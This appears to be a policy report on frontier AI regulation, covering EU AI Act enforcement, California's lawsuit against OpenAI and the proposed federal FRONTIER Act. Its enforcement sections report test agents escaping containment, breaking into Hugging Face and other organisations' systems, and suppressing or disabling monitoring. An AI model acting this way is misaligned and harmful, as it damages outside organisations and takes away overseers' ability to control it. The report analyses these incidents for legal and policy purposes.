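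These figures overstate the threat of fines, because few companies receive the maximum. They also leave out bad publicity, lawsuits and lost customers, which may worry a company more than a $1 million penalty. Still, they suggest that the American laws depend heavily on developers wanting to avoid a public finding that they broke their commitments.

Staffing affects the probability that a regulator detects a breach, so the EU's larger fines don't necessarily deter more. If an understaffed office catches one breach in fifty, a €600 million fine averages €12 million per breach, and a company that gains more than that from each breach still profits on average.

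Losing access to a market can cost more than any of these fines. If a quarter of the example company's turnover came from the EU, it would lose €600 million in sales after about 44 days without that market. Matching the effect of a €600 million fine would take somewhat longer, because a fine comes entirely out of profit, while a company that stops selling also saves some costs. But the losses from a withdrawal have no upper limit and continue until the company solves the problem.

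The threat is also harder to carry out. Thousands of European businesses may have built products on the model, including software firms that did nothing wrong, and a recall would immediately break those products. It would have little effect on weights already downloaded and none on the company's use of the model in its own American offices. The Commission also has to consider the reaction in Washington. Dagens PS quotes Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, who fears that the US administration could treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

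For a late document or an incomplete data summary, a fine is therefore a much more credible threat than a recall. If a model is dangerous, the Commission could block the newest version and leave the previous one on sale, which would be more practical than removing all the company's models from the market. The developer would lose its competitive advantage, but the software firms and their customers could keep working.

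## Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, the European Commission had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model or ordered a model off the market. Its first serious case, like California's, concerns model behaviour during testing, which legislators had barely planned for. During the summer, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered other organisations' computer systems. Rules about sales and use fit these events badly because no customer was using the models.

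### What happened in July

In mid-July, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

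KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) describes a difference between the two cases that could matter legally, although press reports often call both escapes. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get past the company's barriers. Claude faced no such barrier, because a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had left a supposedly simulated environment connected to the real internet. Claude then exploited weak passwords and poorly protected services. OpenAI therefore has to explain why its containment was too weak, while Anthropic has to explain why nobody noticed that the containment was missing.

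In a speech on 9 October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen also mentioned similar incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico.

### From private briefings to formal questions

OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public, officials confirmed on 31 July (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). The Commission's enforcement powers over models began on 2 August, and it used them within the month.

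Mondaq dates the first formal requests for information to Saturday 29 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them the following Tuesday, and quotes a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen from that weekend. One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright. Some later reports merge the two sets and say that all 30 companies were asked about safety. Mondaq's version is more plausible, since relatively few companies make models in the EU's upper tier.

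A Commission spokesman said in September that it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German site Heise, adds that the Commission was building its own secure test environments.

Reports disagree about when the Commission first sent formal questions about the break-ins themselves. Bloomberg dates them to October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a mid-October Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent requests. But Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that "specific questions" about the incidents had gone out the previous Friday, which *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, in Diário de Notícias, gives as 6 November.

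The two companies' names most likely became public in October. Until then, the Commission had refused to say who had received the August requests, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* notes. KultureGeek counts two requests to each company, which fits one in August and one in November. A separate October request is possible but would not match that count.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
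|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic brief the Commission, then go public |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers over models begin |
| 29 August | First formal requests, on safety and on training data |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 6 November | Second request to OpenAI and Anthropic, about the incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission has both companies' replies |
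| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |
| 6 December | The Commission is still assessing the replies |

The scientific panel contributed some of the November questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

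The first of these questions shows how little the Commission knew almost four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that officials learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

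As of the latest news, the Commission has not opened proceedings. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Opening proceedings would not mean that it had found a breach.

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

Some lawyers conclude that the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release leaves the AI Office with no case. If they are right, an unreleased model could damage a hundred European companies during an internal test without its developer breaking the Act. The victims could still rely on other laws on hacking and liability.

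A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a different view. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

This view is attractive in practice but legally awkward, because a provider normally places a model on the market by supplying it to somebody, and OpenAI did not supply its test models to Hugging Face. The official's test also depends partly on luck. If two companies have equally poor containment and only one company's model finds the hole, only that company falls under the Act. By then it is too late for the company to assess the risk in advance, which is the Act's main requirement for it.

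Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the inadequate assessment would be the breach, with the break-in as evidence, so the Commission would not need to show that a model "entered the market" when it hacked a server.

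The companies' lawyers would say that one word in a later article should not override a general exclusion for research. The Commission could answer that the word "development" would have hardly any effect if everything before release were outside the Act. But the word might still have some effect, because companies go on developing models after release, and a lawyer could argue that Article 55 covers only this later work. The Act's text doesn't clearly settle the question, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

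The Commission may be able to avoid the hardest version of this dispute. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes one of the two OpenAI models as unreleased, which suggests that the other was already available. The exclusion covers testing before a model reaches the market, so it is hard to apply to a released model. OpenAI could reply that it was testing an experimental version that was never for sale. The Commission's guidelines would make that reply harder to defend, because they treat later versions from the same training run as one model.

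Anthropic faces a different argument, because the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions and Claude was working on the live internet. Anthropic could say that it never planned a real-world test and believed the environment was a simulation. This is a reasonable response on the exclusion, but it is a poor defence of Anthropic's risk assessment, since checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet is a fairly basic precaution.

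A systemic risk under the Act must have a significant effect on the EU market, which is presumably why the Commission asked about damage in Europe. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen said European websites were among the targets, but there is no public account of how serious the damage was.

The break-ins that the companies disclosed in July also happened before 2 August, when model providers already had duties but could not yet be fined for breaching them. A company could object to a fine for what it did before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk assessment or security remained inadequate afterwards. The answers to its question about what the companies had changed would help it find out.

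### California's suit against OpenAI

California was the first to go to court, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. IBTimes UK lists two claims in the 31-page complaint, neither of them under SB 53.

The first claim uses the Unfair Competition Law, a much older statute against "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or many people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

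The allegations go beyond Hugging Face. Bonta says that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. He called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but these were self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders.

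The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the July attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, return any money or property it acquired unfairly, and pay civil penalties.

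OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

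Other labs also had incidents, which supports Pusateri's point about being singled out, but a shared problem can still be worse, or less well managed, at one company. The two sides also disagree about cooperation. Bonta's office says OpenAI has left "detailed questions" unanswered, even after a subpoena that the Los Angeles Times dates to September and IBTimes UK to October. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

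### Why Bonta may have used an older law

None of the press accounts of the suit mentions SB 53, although California passed it specifically to regulate companies like OpenAI. The complaint could still cite it indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

Bonta probably chose the older law mainly because SB 53 fits the break-in badly. Its reporting duty did not cover the attack, an omission its sponsor has called a mistake. Bonta could instead have argued that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, but the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how long lawyers could spend on a single ambiguous phrase in that document.

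Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can argue that the testing was unfair regardless of what OpenAI's framework promised. He can also challenge misleading statements without overcoming SB 53's exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. And a court can issue an injunction, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a civil penalty.

The money is a weaker reason. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, against a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. There are two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. (The complaint also lists 100 unnamed ones, a device for adding parties later.) If a court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation by both companies, the penalty would be

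80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be $3.5 million. Counting every consumer who read a misleading statement about safety could produce a much larger figure, but the state would have to justify that method. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could easily cost the company more than the penalties.

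The public nuisance claim looks harder to prove. Those directly affected so far are mostly companies and public bodies whose systems the agents entered, so California has to rely heavily on the harm that future incidents might cause. If a judge accepted this argument, the state would have a way to challenge dangerous testing before it caused widespread harm. The unfair competition claim might still go ahead even if the judge rejected the nuisance argument.

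Bonta may also be able to sue for breach of contract. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, reports that he signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. A breach might be easier to prove than a public nuisance, but neither of the two claims is for breach of contract.

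### Other states and countries

Fifteen other state attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, had already written to OpenAI in August. None came from a state with a frontier law. They told OpenAI to keep all relevant records, protect employees who reported misconduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show such tests were safe. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

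In their letter, these officials demanded more than SB 53 lets California order, though a letter can't force OpenAI to stop testing. They relied on laws that apply to any business. New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws were not yet in force.

Accounts of the official response do not mention South Korea or China. South Korea's grace period still rules out most investigations there. China's measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in China, so they would not normally cover a test inside an American company. However, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that some Chinese developers received the European Commission's August requests, though the Commission did not name them.

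### The missing training summaries

The larger set of August requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal compliance dialogues. The Commission asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright rules.

Judging by the choice of recipients, a developer without a summary could apparently avoid this round of formal questions by talking to the AI Office beforehand. This fits the office's preference for dialogue, but it is less helpful to a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her books, because she can't read what the company tells the office in private.

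The requests followed months of poor compliance by leading developers. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in March that four of the five summaries they had found passed their assessment and the fifth, for Microsoft's Phi model, failed. The summary for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI project, received top marks throughout.

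Small teams of researchers managed to write good summaries, which suggests that companies are wrong when they object that the summaries take too much work. This evidence doesn't answer the objection that a detailed summary could help competitors or people planning a copyright claim. A well-funded company may have more to lose from publishing one than a university project does.

Some recipients may also be able to answer that all their models are old enough for the August 2027 deadline. A request for information is an easy way for the AI Office to find out which companies can rely on that date. The duty to publish a summary is much easier to enforce than a duty to assess the risk of loss of control, because an official can see whether a summary is missing.

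### What the voluntary instruments contributed

The EU's Code of Practice has been the most useful voluntary text in these cases. It requires signatories to have outside experts test very capable models, a requirement Virkkunen mistakenly attributed to the Act itself when she spoke to the Portuguese journalists. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so the Commission can press them about outside testing more easily than it can press a company that hasn't, such as Meta.

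Anthropic's case also raises a concern about outside testing, because the configuration error was at an outside partner. The incident is a reason for developers to check their partners' test environments, and for the AI Office to ask who has to do so. It is a much weaker reason to avoid outside testing altogether, since OpenAI's models got out of the company's own environment.

The other voluntary instruments had little visible effect. The two companies' early briefings to the Commission were consistent with the Hiroshima code's call to share information about incidents. But both companies also had reporting commitments under the Code of Practice and knew that EU enforcement was about to begin, so there is no good reason to attribute the briefings to the Hiroshima code.

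The companies' own publications have had more effect. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's report that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. It also cites OpenAI's later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Without these publications, the state would have had less evidence, and outsiders would know less about what went wrong.

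OpenAI published details that no frontier law clearly required it to disclose, and the attorney general quoted them in a lawsuit against the company. That might lead OpenAI, or the next company with an incident, to publish less. Prosecutors could reduce that risk by asking for lower penalties when a company reports an incident promptly and in full.

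## How the instruments influence and displace one another

No federal law on frontier models blocked California from suing OpenAI in November. A bill in Congress would probably let that lawsuit proceed but stop California from enforcing much of SB 53. The bill takes most of its requirements from SB 53 and the laws that followed it.

### Nine frameworks side by side

A CSIS comparison covering texts up to June 2026 found the main elements of the Seoul commitments in eight other texts. The eight are SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, the vetoed SB 1047, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU Code, and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. The researchers recorded which measures each text contained, then compared the models, companies and risks the texts covered.

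All the texts include a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation, and all except Anthropic's proposal also include security measures such as protecting model weights. They differ much more in which models, companies and risks they cover. The EU rules cover more models, kinds of risk and kinds of harm than any current state law.

The agreement is real, but it is easy to overstate because the nine decisions were not independent. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards SB 53 once its final text existed. The sample includes no Chinese, Japanese or South Korean text. This kind of comparison also counts California's duty to describe risk thresholds alongside the EU's much longer procedure. CSIS makes at least one mistake, giving Illinois a 15-day deadline for most incident reports when the act sets 72 hours.

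### Three explanations for the agreement

One explanation is the "Brussels effect", law professor Anu Bradford's term for how the size of the EU market spreads EU rules abroad. Companies may apply these rules everywhere because separate products cost too much, or other legislatures may copy the rules.

The dates suggest that the American frontier laws did not originate in the EU's Code. SB 1047 already contained all four common elements when California's governor vetoed it in September 2024, ten months before the EU published the Code. The states took their compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 order, which CSIS says EU negotiators also used as a benchmark. They didn't adopt the EU's lower threshold, its power to designate smaller models or its coverage of mass manipulation.

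EU influence is more plausible elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues note that the legal category of "general-purpose AI" comes from the AI Act. South Korea also passed its own law six months after the EU, with a similar list of high-risk uses. That similarity may not come from the EU, though, since any legislature worried about unfair decisions would probably think of hiring and credit.

CSIS prefers a second explanation, that the same people and companies shaped all the texts. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was vice-chair of another working group and co-wrote the report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Many campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, as did Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Ideas could easily have spread through these shared participants,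 but the overlap doesn't show who persuaded whom.

The third explanation, an argument by Christoph that Schwab and colleagues summarise, is that companies can divide their compliance by market more easily under AI rules than under data protection rules. Companies had to rebuild their data systems for the EU's privacy law, and keeping a weaker system elsewhere made no sense. An AI company, by contrast, can sell one model everywhere and give European officials a long risk report and everyone else a short one. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, whose safeguards may require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda, whom the same paper cites, goes further and argues that signatories will follow the Code's measures worldwide because those measures apply to the model.

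If a company tests only once whether its model can help with biological weapons, Californians benefit from a test that only the EU required, even if they never see the full report. The EU would have changed the company's conduct in America without changing American law. This may help explain why companies accepted similar texts, since producing one more document takes little extra work, but it can't explain why legislators wrote them.

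| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU market power | Other laws copy features peculiar to the EU; companies follow the Code for models they don't sell in Europe | The state laws lack those features; little is public about unsold models |
| Shared companies and experts | Common elements appear before EU rules apply; countries outside the network write different rules | SB 1047 and the Seoul commitments had the elements in 2024; China's rules differ, but so do its aims |
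| One model, different paperwork | The same weights and safeguards everywhere, with fuller documents in Europe | The required documents differ; outsiders can't compare the weights |

Meta hasn't signed the Code, so comparing it with the signatories would be a useful test of the Code's influence. If Meta tests its models as thoroughly as the signatories do, the Code is probably not the main reason the signatories test theirs. Delayed European releases could also provide evidence. A company that adds safeguards before its European launch is changing its product as well as its documentation, and the AI Office could check for this by requesting both the European version and the one released earlier elsewhere.

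For now, shared authorship is the best-supported explanation of the laws' wording. There is much less evidence about what companies do differently in each market.

### When one regime accepts another

Under most of these laws, complying with another law does not count as compliance. California's SB 53 makes a narrow exception for incident reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard then satisfies California's reporting rule by meeting that standard, and violates California law if it does not.

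The exception doesn't cover safety frameworks or foreign law, so a report to the EU's AI Office doesn't count under California law. The EU's AI Act is only slightly more flexible. It lets assessors from outside the EU check high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but they must apply EU requirements.

Developers can still reuse their compliance work. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates international standards, so a company could publish a version of its EU framework in California, though it would have to meet both sets of deadlines.

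### The executive order against state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (pre-emption). Congress has so far declined to pre-empt state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut states off from part of a federal broadband fund if their AI rules were "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules already override some conflicting state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy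 group, replied that the commission has no such authority.

The order can't repeal a state law, and it didn't stop the largest states from regulating AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois followed in July. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president's warning.

Federal pressure may have worked better in smaller states. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a lighter one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The evidence is clearer in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a frontier law with the same compute threshold as California's. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then called it "an unfixable bill" in a letter to the state Senate's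 majority leader, and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating how companies develop models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July.

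In several respects the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter than the state laws it would displace:

- Developers would have to report stolen weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt.
- A start-up with little revenue could face the main duties. The test is more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
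- The very largest developers would need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company followed its own plan.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including its development and use inside the company.

In exchange, section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It would also stop states from enforcing existing rules in these areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that use AI and protect children. California's protections for whistleblowers would probably survive too, since they fall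 outside the three areas.

The override covers more developers than the federal duties that would replace the state rules. Those duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but section 9 protects developers of any AI model. A state could not require a catastrophic-risk plan from the developer of a small protein-design model, even though the federal bill wouldn't require one either. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the federal duties to smaller models.

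California could also lose its power to enforce SB 53's framework duty up to a year before the federal replacement takes effect. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, section 9 would presumably apply at once, because it has no later start date, but developers would not need a federal safety framework or audit until 1 March 2028. According to Capitol Releases, AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements are ready.

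### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

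It would also turn the federal rules from a maximum into a minimum standard. Under an outline that Trahan released on 19 November, the bill would override only state laws that are less protective than it is. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the full text was still unpublished.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | November outline |
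|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not regulate | How companies develop models | Catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Areas where their rules are weaker than the bill's |
| How long the bar would last | Three years, unless renewed | No end date | Not yet public |
| SB 53's framework duty | Blocked | Blocked, according to the sponsors | Survives if more protective |
| California's AB 2013, on training-data summaries | Blocked | Probably survives | Probably survives |
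| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |

The override's end date has already caused confusion. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia criticised a three-year override in this bill, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit was in the June draft. The bill as introduced covers fewer subjects than the draft, but its override is permanent unless Congress changes it.

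The bill is not close to becoming law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

A new version would have difficulty getting enough votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House if every member votes. The Democrats will therefore need Republican support, and usually the president's. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting a bill that sets a floor instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

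### One national rule, or a minimum

Supporters of a single rule argue that fifty state laws would slow American companies. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin warning of "falling behind China". Matt Schruers of CCIA, a technology trade group, told the panel Keith covered that states may define AI products differently and that the cost of inconsistent rules falls most heavily on small businesses.

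That worry is reasonable for state AI laws in general but weaker for frontier laws. Few small businesses train models with 10^26 FLOP, and the three state laws are so alike that a developer can mostly write one framework for all of them. CCIA's chief economist estimates that a national override would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence of the cost of SB 53.

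A better argument for federal rules is that catastrophic risks can cross state borders, and no state agency has the federal government's intelligence services or could suspend a model nationwide. Even Fiefia, who wants states to keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

This argument supports a federal law more than it supports a ceiling. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft would stop states from addressing new harms. The break-in at Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover, shows why that could matter. California can amend the law next year. Under a ceiling, only Congress could close a similar gap in the federal rules, and it has yet to pass a law on frontier models.

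State laws also give Congress provisions to copy. CSIS notes that the June draft took its main requirements from state frontier bills and its use of outside verifiers from a model that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had much less to borrow.

A federal floor can be hard to apply because somebody must decide which law is more protective. New York requires companies to report stolen model weights within 72 hours, but only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a federal law covered every theft but allowed 15 days, New York's deadline would be stricter and its definition narrower. Judges who compared the laws clause by clause might require companies to report every theft within 72 hours. If they compared the laws as a whole, New York's rule might no longer apply. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying which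 method to use.

### American pressure on the EU

The US government cannot pre-empt EU law, but it can use trade restrictions to deter enforcement. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. His complaint was about rules for digital services and markets rather than the AI Act, but he could easily make the same threat over a large fine on OpenAI. Anton Leicht, an analyst cited by Schwab and colleagues, considers EU enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

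The effect of American influence is hard to measure. The EU has delayed its high-risk duties, but late technical standards are enough to explain much of the delay. The Commission has also continued its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence would be the Commission dropping a case after a tariff threat, or treating American developers more gently than France's Mistral for a similar breach.

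California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the federal restrictions on two Anthropic models also weaken the complaint of discrimination. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the US government might instead ask the EU to accept compliance with federal law as sufficient. The Commission would have reason to refuse for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, because the Act would not cover them.
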